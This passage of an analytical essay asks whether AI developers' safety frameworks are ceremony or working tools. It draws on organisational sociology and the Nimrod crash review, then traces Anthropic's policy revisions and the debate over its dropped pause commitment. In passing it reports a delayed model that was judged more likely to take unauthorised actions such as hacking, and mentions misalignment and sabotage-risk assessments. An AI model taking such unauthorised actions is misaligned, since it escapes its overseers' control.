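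Adopting the expected structure benefits an organisation even when it does little for the work, because investors, customers and governments are more willing to trust the organisation and less likely to question what it does. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a company that pays for econometric analyses of its plans. Perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes them, but they reassure investors, and if a plan fails the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. An organisation without the expected structure looks negligent, so No Smoking signs protect a company from that charge whether or not anyone enforces them.

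The structures an organisation is expected to have come as general rules, which may not suit the particular cases in its work. A bus company, for example, has to serve its required routes even if the buses are empty. Managers who tried to hold the work strictly to the rules would mostly produce a public record of how badly the rules fit. If they refused the ceremony or admitted that it doesn't match the work, the organisation would lose legitimacy. They could also promise reform, but that would mean conceding that the present arrangements are inadequate.

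Organisations usually allow a gap between their formal policy and their actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff sort out practical problems informally, professionals work without close supervision, and managers replace goals they might miss with goals they can hardly fail to meet. For example, Meyer and Rowan write that "hospitals treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates.

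A gap like this survives only if nobody looks at it closely. Organisations therefore keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into another formality. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and governments cooperate, often accepting credentials at face value because that is more stable and certain than inspecting. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan argue that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since people who publicly commit themselves to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. An AI company with sincere, hard-working safety staff could therefore still have ceremonial safety practices.

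Some organisations are more prone to ceremony than others. Where buyers can easily judge the product, efficiency tends to decide who succeeds. Schools and research units produce things that are hard to judge, so they depend more on other people's confidence in them. An AI developer produces both kinds of thing. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but can't find out whether it would help someone make a weapon, or whether the developer tested for that properly. If Meyer and Rowan are right, customers can be expected to inspect the product closely but take the safety documents mostly on trust.

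### When faithful work misses its goal

By 2012, organisations faced more pressure to be accountable and transparent, and found it harder to ignore their own policies. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that scholars had focused on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. An organisation with a means-ends gap does what its policy requires, but the work no longer serves the policy's goal or never did.

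Suppose a developer's framework calls for a test of difficult laboratory questions, chosen when a high score would have been a real warning. Some years later every new model scores high, and staff have learned that a high score is weak evidence that a model could guide a novice through the actual work. They still run the test carefully and report the result honestly, so an auditor who compared the company's conduct with its policy would find nothing wrong.

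This kind of decoupling best fits a practice that has outlasted its function, because the practice can stay the same while the models change, until it can no longer be used to answer the question. A gap between policy and practice, by contrast, can exist from the day a company adopts the policy.

Bromley and Powell expected gaps between means and ends where it is hard to tell whether an activity produces its intended result. Preventing an AI catastrophe is an extreme example. A year without one could mean that the safeguards are good, or that they are useless and the models are still too weak to do much harm. They also predicted that, as side effects, organisations would become more complex internally, divert resources from their core goals and reform themselves perpetually. Such reform is easy to find among AI developers. Anthropic's policy, for example, reached version 3.3 in less than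 three years. But a company steadily improving a useful tool would also issue new versions.

To call a practice ceremony, one would have to show that people keep it up for the sake of appearances. A gap between its means and its ends isn't enough, because a routine can also be merely outdated, as Hobsbawm allowed. Staff may keep running a bad test because they believe in it or haven't got round to replacing it, so evidence about the test's quality can't settle whether it is ceremony.

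### Checking as a source of comfort

Outside checks, which seem the obvious remedy, can develop the same fault. In *The Audit Society* (1999), the accounting professor Michael Power studied how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. He argues that people came to expect more of audits than audits could deliver. Auditors can't examine everything a large organisation does, so they examine its own system of controls. The organisation then has to build a system that auditors can examine, with the right records in the right form.

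An audit ends with the auditor's opinion that things are in order. Readers can seldom tell how much knowledge supports that opinion, and it mostly gives them comfort. A scandal doesn't necessarily weaken their faith in auditing, because people tend to blame the particular auditor and ask for more auditing.

Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, later asked why auditing keeps growing despite decades of criticism from academics and practitioners. His explanation starts with the audit trail, the record that lets someone else check what was done. People who have to produce this record get into the habit of producing it, so the practice creates the conditions for its own survival. This supplies some of the mechanism missing from Hobsbawm's remark about spurs and wigs. But Power also writes that auditing may add value as well as subvert it.

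A system card is partly an audit trail that records which tests the developer ran and who helped. A reader may find the list reassuring without learning what result would have counted as bad. GPT-4's card had this weakness. Anthropic seems to have had this danger in mind in 2023, when it distinguished test results from a mere promise to test.

### The Nimrod safety case

Safety work has turned into ceremony in older industries, sometimes when people's lives depended on it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report on the crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, describes one example in detail. British regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, to find and deal with catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case. The document took nearly four years and cost more than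 £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these was hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from a hot duct close to fuel, which destroyed the aircraft. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had completed the job. QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team didn't read them carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable".

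In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. He called the result "paper safety". He said that consultants padded such documents to give them a "thud factor" and to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors looked at the process instead of the substance.

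Much of this was familiar from the railways. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had heard that operators relied on consultants to write their safety cases and produced them mainly to satisfy the regulations. One witness, a former railway inspector, complained from experience that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. This complaint closely resembles Power's argument.

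The Nimrod case doesn't fit the idea of a practice outlasting its function very well, though. The ministry had only just begun to require these documents, and this one was poor work "from start to finish". Its main fault was a gap between policy and practice, because the project team didn't follow its own safety plan. The case does show that a safety document can be a formality even when the requirement for it is nearly new.

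The failure came to light only after a crash. In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority, according to his statement that day. He wanted the armed services to write the documents themselves, keep them short and call them "Risk Cases", because the name "safety case" implies that safety has already been established. The new name didn't last, and the military's current manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still describes safety cases. It also still starts from the claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe, though only for a stated operation in a stated environment. It tells readers not to use its worked example as a template, because the thinking matters more than the diagram.

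Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable if people use them properly, and he never proposed to abolish them. He wanted the people who operate an aircraft to do the thinking, with an independent regulator over them. In AI, the developer's own staff already write most of the safety documents, so outsourcing is less of a problem, but an independent regulator is largely missing.

### Plans for disasters that nobody could manage

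In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied the plans that organisations sometimes have to produce for disasters they have almost no experience of and probably couldn't control. He called them "fantasy documents". His cases include plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill in open water, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station on Long Island and protecting American civilians in a nuclear war.

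Clarke argues that these plans serve as rhetoric. They present an uncertainty that nobody can measure as a risk that experts are handling, which persuades regulators and the public that someone is in charge. Planners usually do this by treating the disaster as a larger version of something familiar. Oil companies extrapolated from small spills, and civil-defence officials from peacetime evacuations. The planners needn't be lying, and many believe in their plans.

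Only one of the three plans was tested in a real emergency. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, the industry's plan called for equipment to reach a spill within about five hours. It took more than twelve, because the barge that should have carried the equipment was under repair. On Long Island, Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that no evacuation plan could protect its residents and refused to take part in one. The Shoreham power station was built but never went into commercial operation. The plans for nuclear war have never been tested in one.

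Shoreham is the most useful of the three precedents for AI because it shows that people can expose a fantasy document before a disaster if the plan requires the cooperation of someone who can refuse. Outsiders have no such opportunity when a company carries out its safety framework by itself.

Clarke's account of how planners lean on familiar events also applies to AI Safety Levels, which describe an unfamiliar danger in terms of a familiar one, the laboratory pathogen. But much of an AI framework is easier to test than the fantasy documents Clarke studied, which mostly set out what people would do once a disaster had begun. It concerns safeguards that work before any disaster, and testers can attack those today to see whether they hold.

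### Safety clutter

*Safety clutter* (2018), by Drew Rae and colleagues, gives a less dramatic account of useless safety work. The term covers procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the actual work safer. Clutter builds up through duplication, when several forms cover the same hazard; through generalisation, when managers apply a precaution for one kind of job to every job; and through over-specification, when a procedure gives far more detail than the task needs.

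The paper's most important point is that safety work is easier to add than to remove. Accidents, audits and new regulations prompt people to add checks, and whoever proposes one looks responsible. Occasions to remove a check are rare. Someone would have to show that it does nothing, which is difficult when the harm it addresses is rare, and would risk the blame if an accident followed. A check can therefore survive for years in an organisation where nearly everyone privately thinks it useless.

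Rae and colleagues explain clutter without assuming that organisations want legitimacy among outsiders, although fear of looking careless plays a similar part inside the organisation. Conscientious people produce clutter, one reasonable addition at a time. Clutter also has no equivalent of the crash that exposed the Nimrod safety case, because useless work seldom causes a visible failure. Many companies have tried to clear it out, but Rae and colleagues expect these efforts to succeed only temporarily unless the companies change how they add safety work.

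System cards could accumulate sections that no longer serve a purpose. Developers add a section for each new danger, and a developer that dropped an old test would be asked what it was hiding. But a card's length is weak evidence of clutter, because models can also do more than before, which gives developers more to report.

### The argument from self-written rules

People who apply this reasoning to AI developers usually start from the incentives. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher makes this argument on behalf of the Midas Project, an organisation that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. The company with the most to gain from releasing a model also defines what counts as safe enough and decides whether the model has met that standard. Gallagher thinks this arrangement produces predictable results whoever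 the people involved are, because a company that pauses loses ground to competitors that don't. She doesn't consider them negligent.

She grants that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, since they understood the technology best and regulators couldn't keep up. But she draws a comparison with accounting in the United States, where an expert non-profit body writes the standards for company accounts, a federal agency oversees that body, and nobody thinks a public company should write the accounting rules for its own audit. She adds that bringing in auditors wouldn't be enough, because a company can easily pass an audit against an undemanding standard. In Bromley and Powell's terms, the auditor would be certifying the means even though they didn't achieve the end.

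Gallagher concentrates on what it costs a company to keep its promises. Meyer and Rowan supply the other half of the argument, which is what a company gains by having made them. If a safety policy only cost money, developers wouldn't publish one, and if it only brought trust, they would have no reason to bend it. Put the two together and one would expect companies to keep publishing policies while weakening whichever parts become expensive. METR's survey fits this fairly well, since what some frameworks lacked was capability thresholds, the parts most likely to delay a product. (It fits other explanations too, such as some companies having started later or having less dangerous models.)

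In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that responsible scaling policies by themselves "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." They reasoned that frontier development depends on investors and suppliers of computing power who won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns, so even a company that started out caring mainly about safety would have to act like a profit-maximiser to keep its access to money and chips.

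In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". This is strong testimony because he was inside the company and had no obvious reason to help its critics. The prediction was largely right. By Gallagher's account, the new version abandoned Anthropic's binding commitments, although the company still publishes a policy under the same name.

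But Anthropic's removal of the promise is poor evidence that the original policy was ceremonial. A company can keep a purely ceremonial promise indefinitely without inconvenience, because nobody expects the company to act on it. Anthropic felt pressure from its promise and removed it, which suggests that the promise still constrained the company. The episode is better evidence for a narrower worry, that companies will remove the parts of a policy that constrain them and keep the parts that reassure people.

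*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) goes further and suggests that adding governance can reduce control. Frimpong distinguishes the visible apparatus of governance, such as committees, policies and audits, from an organisation's actual ability to change or stop an AI system. He argues that as regulation grows, an organisation spreads authority over so many departments that nobody clearly holds it. It also sets up bodies that look responsible but can't veto anything, and comes to depend on outside suppliers for systems it doesn't fully understand. He calls the fourth mechanism "authority paralysis".

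Frimpong offers this as a hypothesis and hasn't tested it. He also has in mind banks, hospitals and public bodies that use AI, so his point about suppliers hardly applies to a company that builds its own models. His points about scattered authority and committees without a veto could apply to a developer. They suggest that it is more useful to ask who in a company's safety structure can stop a release than how large the structure is.

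### What incentives can't establish

All of this makes ceremony likely enough to be worth looking for, but it doesn't show that the practices have become ceremony at any particular company. Karnofsky said that the pressure was enormous, but that he didn't believe it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. One may doubt his judgement of his own company, but the pressure alone doesn't prove him wrong.

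Research on other industries gives a further reason for caution about inferring motives. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some did so deliberately, typically when they knew much more about their own conduct than outsiders did. Others drifted into it because the people they answered to wanted incompatible things. AI developers are in both situations, since outsiders know little about their internal work, and investors, governments and safety researchers want different things from them. Their incentives therefore don't show whether any gap between their policies and practice is deliberate.

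The older cases have a selection problem. The government asked Haddon-Cave to investigate because an aircraft had crashed, Clarke picked plans that he thought were fantasies, and Rae and colleagues set out to describe useless work. Safety cases that work, for example by leading an engineer to move a fuel pipe, don't prompt public inquiries. We can learn from these examples that safety work sometimes turns into ceremony, and what it looks like when it does, but not how often it happens.

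The theory also fits opposite findings too easily. Someone who already believes that safety documents are ceremony can dismiss a long one as padding and a short one as empty. They can see constant revision as Bromley and Powell's perpetual reform, and a lack of revision as proof that nobody uses the document. To be worth much, the theory has to rule something out. Outsiders can check one of Meyer and Rowan's claims, that ceremonial organisations try to minimise inspection. OpenAI's use of outside testers on GPT-4 counts somewhat against the theory. But OpenAI chose the testers and the terms, and a company that wanted only the appearance of inspection would prefer that arrangement.

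The Nimrod review suggests a more practical approach, because its evidence of ceremony was in the paperwork before the crash. BAE had left the fatal hazard open and unclassified, and a careful reader of its reports in 2004 could probably have discovered this. Anyone who suspects an AI developer of ceremony can look for the same signs: known problems still unresolved when the company approved a release, reviewers who approved documents they hadn't read, or staff who run the model but have never heard of the policy that governs it. Published cards and frameworks will sometimes reveal the unresolved problems. Finding the other signs would usually require access to the company's internal records or an employee willing to talk.

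## The view that they are working tools under revision

Developers explain the constant rewriting of their safety frameworks more favourably, saying that people who use a tool discover its faults and change it. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, in September 2023, language models did little more than chat, and a document unchanged since then would probably be useless by now. By Hobsbawm's test, this readiness to change is characteristic of a technical routine and counts against calling the frameworks a tradition.

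The best-documented revision is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. Anthropic published its reasons, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at length. Critics replied in detail. The revision is also hard for the developers to defend, because it removed Anthropic's promise to pause.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of changes since the first version. The main ones are these:

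| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a general case that a model is well short of each threshold; extends the testing interval from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds thresholds for weapons development and AI research; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
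| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the implied duty to pause with risk reports, a roadmap and some outside review |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; notes that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
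| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a risk report |

Some of this looks like ordinary maintenance. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and in some tests its staff had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Reporting so short a delay suggests that the company was checking its work against the policy. But the same update extended the interval that Anthropic had just missed. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had made teams test often rather than well, which is plausible, though a sceptic could equally say that it broke a rule and then relaxed it.

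The timing of the two changes in spring 2025 makes them harder to accept as maintenance. At the end of March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped in levels. In May it put its ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time, and that month version 2.2 narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that a few employees who might steal a model mattered less than a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that any number of users could copy. That may well be right, but Anthropic made the argument just as it had to meet the standard.

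### What version 3.0 removed and added

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause, alone if necessary, whenever its safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, lists other changes. Anthropic no longer specifies safeguards two levels ahead. A security standard meant to stop foreign states from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation to the whole industry, as did a looser form of the "affirmative case" about misalignment. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. It did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

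The new policy sets out both Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry, and the two can differ widely. For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage consists of ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and better attacks on its own safeguards. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

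The largest addition is the risk report, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers all the company's public models, as well as internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It has to state how large the overall risk is and whether the benefits justify it. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself.

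Outside review is the most limited of the additions. Reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic would read a nearly complete risk report and publish their criticisms. But Anthropic must arrange this in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge it. The second, added in version 3.2, is when the Trust asks for a review.

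Anthropic still has some duties to pause, but they depend on what rivals do. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither duty applies in the most likely situation, where several companies have similarly capable models and at least one of them is careless. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if others were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others are strict.

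Nearly all these remaining duties depend on whether a model counts as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled its pace, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Under version 3.4, the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic explains that the threshold should catch runaway acceleration, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, the duties may begin later as a result.

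### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and had argued for the change within Anthropic for about a year. By his account, the original idea had three goals. A company that had publicly tied a dangerous ability to a safeguard would hurry to build the safeguard, if only to avoid embarrassment. Governments could turn practices that companies had tried out into law. And the testing would help people agree on how dangerous the models were. He writes that a long pause by one company alone was never a core goal, although many people assumed it was.

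Karnofsky thinks the first goal worked where the target was hard but achievable, and he credits the policy with giving Anthropic better defences against jailbreaks than it would otherwise have had. The third goal ran into what he calls a grey zone. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The original plan had assumed there would be a clear moment when a company could stop and raise the alarm. Karnofsky expects that a company which stopped in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm, and would mostly help its competitors.

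The higher levels also set targets that he considers out of reach. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without halting development, or nearly halting it, possibly for years. Staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries for a personal best than when he tries for the world record.

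Anthropic supports this part of the argument with a report in which RAND, a research organisation, calls its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate the next standard in Anthropic's old policy with SL4, one level lower. So the quotation doesn't show that Anthropic's next standard was impossible to meet, a claim that rests mainly on Karnofsky's judgement.

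His most interesting reason is that he expects people to write more candidly in a risk report, because no particular conclusion triggers a penalty. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required it to stop or slow down alone. That would have hurt the company badly and, he thinks, done little good for anyone else. This created the enormous pressure he described to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities.

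This is a real problem, but any rule with serious consequences creates it. A factory has a motive to under-report its emissions if high readings would close it down, and the usual remedy is to have somebody else take the readings. Anthropic moved towards that remedy by introducing outside review, but only after removing the consequence, and it made the review compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky says this is because outside review is high-stakes and experimental, and because suitable reviewers without ties to the company are hard to find.

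### A sacred cow, or a rope

Karnofsky complains that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow". He had always regarded it as a first version, and says he would have argued for something far less ambitious if he had known how hard it would be to change. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that any loosening is dishonourable.

Karnofsky's complaint is close to Hobsbawm's distinction between technical routine and tradition. He is saying that outsiders have mistaken the first for the second, and so resist improvements as fox-hunters would resist a better hat. Version 3.0 also fits poorly with the theory that the policy was ceremony. Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation to keep an impressive promise and quietly detach it from the work. Anthropic could easily have done that by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could comply without much trouble.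 It considered this, decided that it would defeat the intended spirit of the policy, and accepted the bad publicity instead.

But a promise, unlike a helmet, can be useful because it is hard to change. Karnofsky himself mentions the idea of "binding ourselves to the mast", after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The rope had to hold when he wanted to get free. If the policy was meant partly to restrain Anthropic when restraint became difficult, then it needed to be hard to change, and easy revision isn't a sign that it is working well. Hobsbawm's test does not distinguish a rule that people keep out of reverence from one that they deliberately made hard to break.

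The main critics aren't attached to the old form for its own sake, either. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. His objection is that people relied on it.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

According to Habryka, Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Those conversations were private, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces a public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger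 has since explained that he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks people have taken this exchange out of context, but he concedes that in 2023 and 2024 many staff, himself included, presented the commitments as more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this was poor judgement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls the change a breach of trust. He thanks Anthropic for announcing it before it had to, and he doesn't argue that the company should pause merely because it once said it would. He objects that Anthropic benefited from the impression that its promises were firmer, since people relied on them and staff used them to answer critics. He concludes that the experiment of a company binding itself is over, and that Anthropic should describe its plans as intentions and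 stop using the word "commitment".

Karnofsky replies that the escape clauses were always there. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and METR's first description of such policies allowed a company to carry on if others were racing ahead recklessly. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. Mowshowitz grants that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made the promises, and cites Habryka and Thomas as saying that Karnofsky never described them so strongly.

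The answer is true but incomplete, because the escape clauses became broader, a change Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. By the second version it was enough that another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Even then, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0 it can reach a threshold first. A careful reader of the first policy, footnotes included, could not have inferred this from its escape clause. They could only have known that Anthropic might rewrite the whole document, which is true of any company policy.

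Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they think less was lost than it seems. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later invoke the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because the second would have tempted Anthropic to claim that it was adding little to the total risk. But they also think it could have made more unilateral promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for its most capable models. And if no company can act alone without falling behind, they argue, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

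### The other developers and the AI Safety Index

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has made its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Like the clause in the second version of Anthropic's policy, it applies only after another developer has acted. Google DeepMind and Meta have also withdrawn earlier commitments to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

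The same revisions broadened the frameworks, even as they removed the provisions that could stop a product. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and models used only internally, and Meta's explains in more detail how it identifies risks. This fits the suspicion that companies are dropping the provisions that constrain their own actions while keeping those that reassure the public. It also fits Karnofsky's argument that no company can keep a promise to pause alone. If he is right, we would expect all of them to drop the same provisions.

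The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference on AI, produces the Index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

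Anthropic again got the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D, and the other four companies have no framework. But the reviewers' harshest criticism was of changes to the leading frameworks. The Index describes the weakening of promises to pause as a "moving goalpost" that has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The two judgements are compatible, because Anthropic's framework can be the most detailed of the group and still be weaker than it was.

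It is unclear how widely the panel shared the harsher view. The summary attributes it to "reviewers", but the detailed findings attribute the remark about undermining frameworks to one reviewer, who blamed Anthropic's retreat in particular. The institute keeps individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. None of this affects the factual finding that four leading companies have weakened their promises to pause, but letter grades don't help much in judging whether they were wrong to do so.

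### Telling revision from retreat

One way to judge a revision is to ask who gains from it. Anthropic clearly gained from version 3.0, because it no longer risks having to choose between halting its business and breaking its word. A company that cared only about safety might have made the same change, but Anthropic's gain is a reason to want better evidence than its own account. Some later changes have no obvious commercial benefit for Anthropic. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to veto the choice of reviewers.

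It also matters whether the company gave its reason before the rule became inconvenient. Anthropic said that it was acting before it reached the higher levels, and Karnofsky argued that a change at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal to other developers. But one threshold was already close. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold at which the company would have to make an affirmative case about misalignment, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic abolished both the threshold and the duty. Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a year, so that model can't have been the original cause. Anthropic also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which covered some of the same ground, but the company still removed the duty when it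 was about to apply.

The most demanding test is whether the replacement serves the same purposes, and the promise to pause had several. One was to motivate Anthropic's own staff, and the roadmap seems to be a reasonable substitute for that so far. By April the company had launched the security research projects it had promised. In October it met a goal of finding jailbreaks with its own automated system at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific, and the company had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of reaching it.

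The promise was also meant to work as an alarm, and its replacement is a weaker one. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, approves of the emphasis on public risk reports but worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment alerts anyone. A company could report that the danger had become unacceptable, but it would do so in a long document about a model that people were already using. Karnofsky also acknowledges that the policy's text does little to ensure good reports. He is relying on sincere staff and on outsiders who compare different companies' reports. A less sincere company could adopt the same policy and publish perfunctory reports.

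The promise was also meant to stop Anthropic from going ahead with a dangerous model, and outside the two cases that depend on its rivals, nothing binding has replaced it. Anthropic can still choose to hold back, as it did in November 2026. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a model's release and limited employees' use of it because, without stronger safeguards, people were more likely to misuse it and it was more likely to take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) instead describes a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. By either account the decision was voluntary, and the current policy sets no threshold for hacking.

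The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down without a rule, but it was short and perhaps not very costly. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% on the news. Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants the field to slow down, but he still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to build its successor, while Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. Version 3.0 introduced the same gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself.

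In the spring, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and lost something important by doing so. Six weeks probably doesn't meet that condition. His response to the essay, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), still called the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

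## The view that public display itself constrains companies

Even a promise that a company can withdraw may affect what it does while the promise is in force. Anthropic's commitment to pause stood for more than two years, and according to Karnofsky, the company built better defences against jailbreaks in that time than it otherwise would have. Companies may publish safety documents largely for show, and publishing them may still change what the companies do.

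When a company describes its precautions in public, staff, customers and critics come to expect them. If they find the precautions missing, the company loses trust and perhaps employees. A company that had kept quiet would probably lose less. Psychologists have found that people often think worse of a hypocrite than of someone who never endorsed the rule. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the company's statement was sincere.

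### Talk that runs ahead of action

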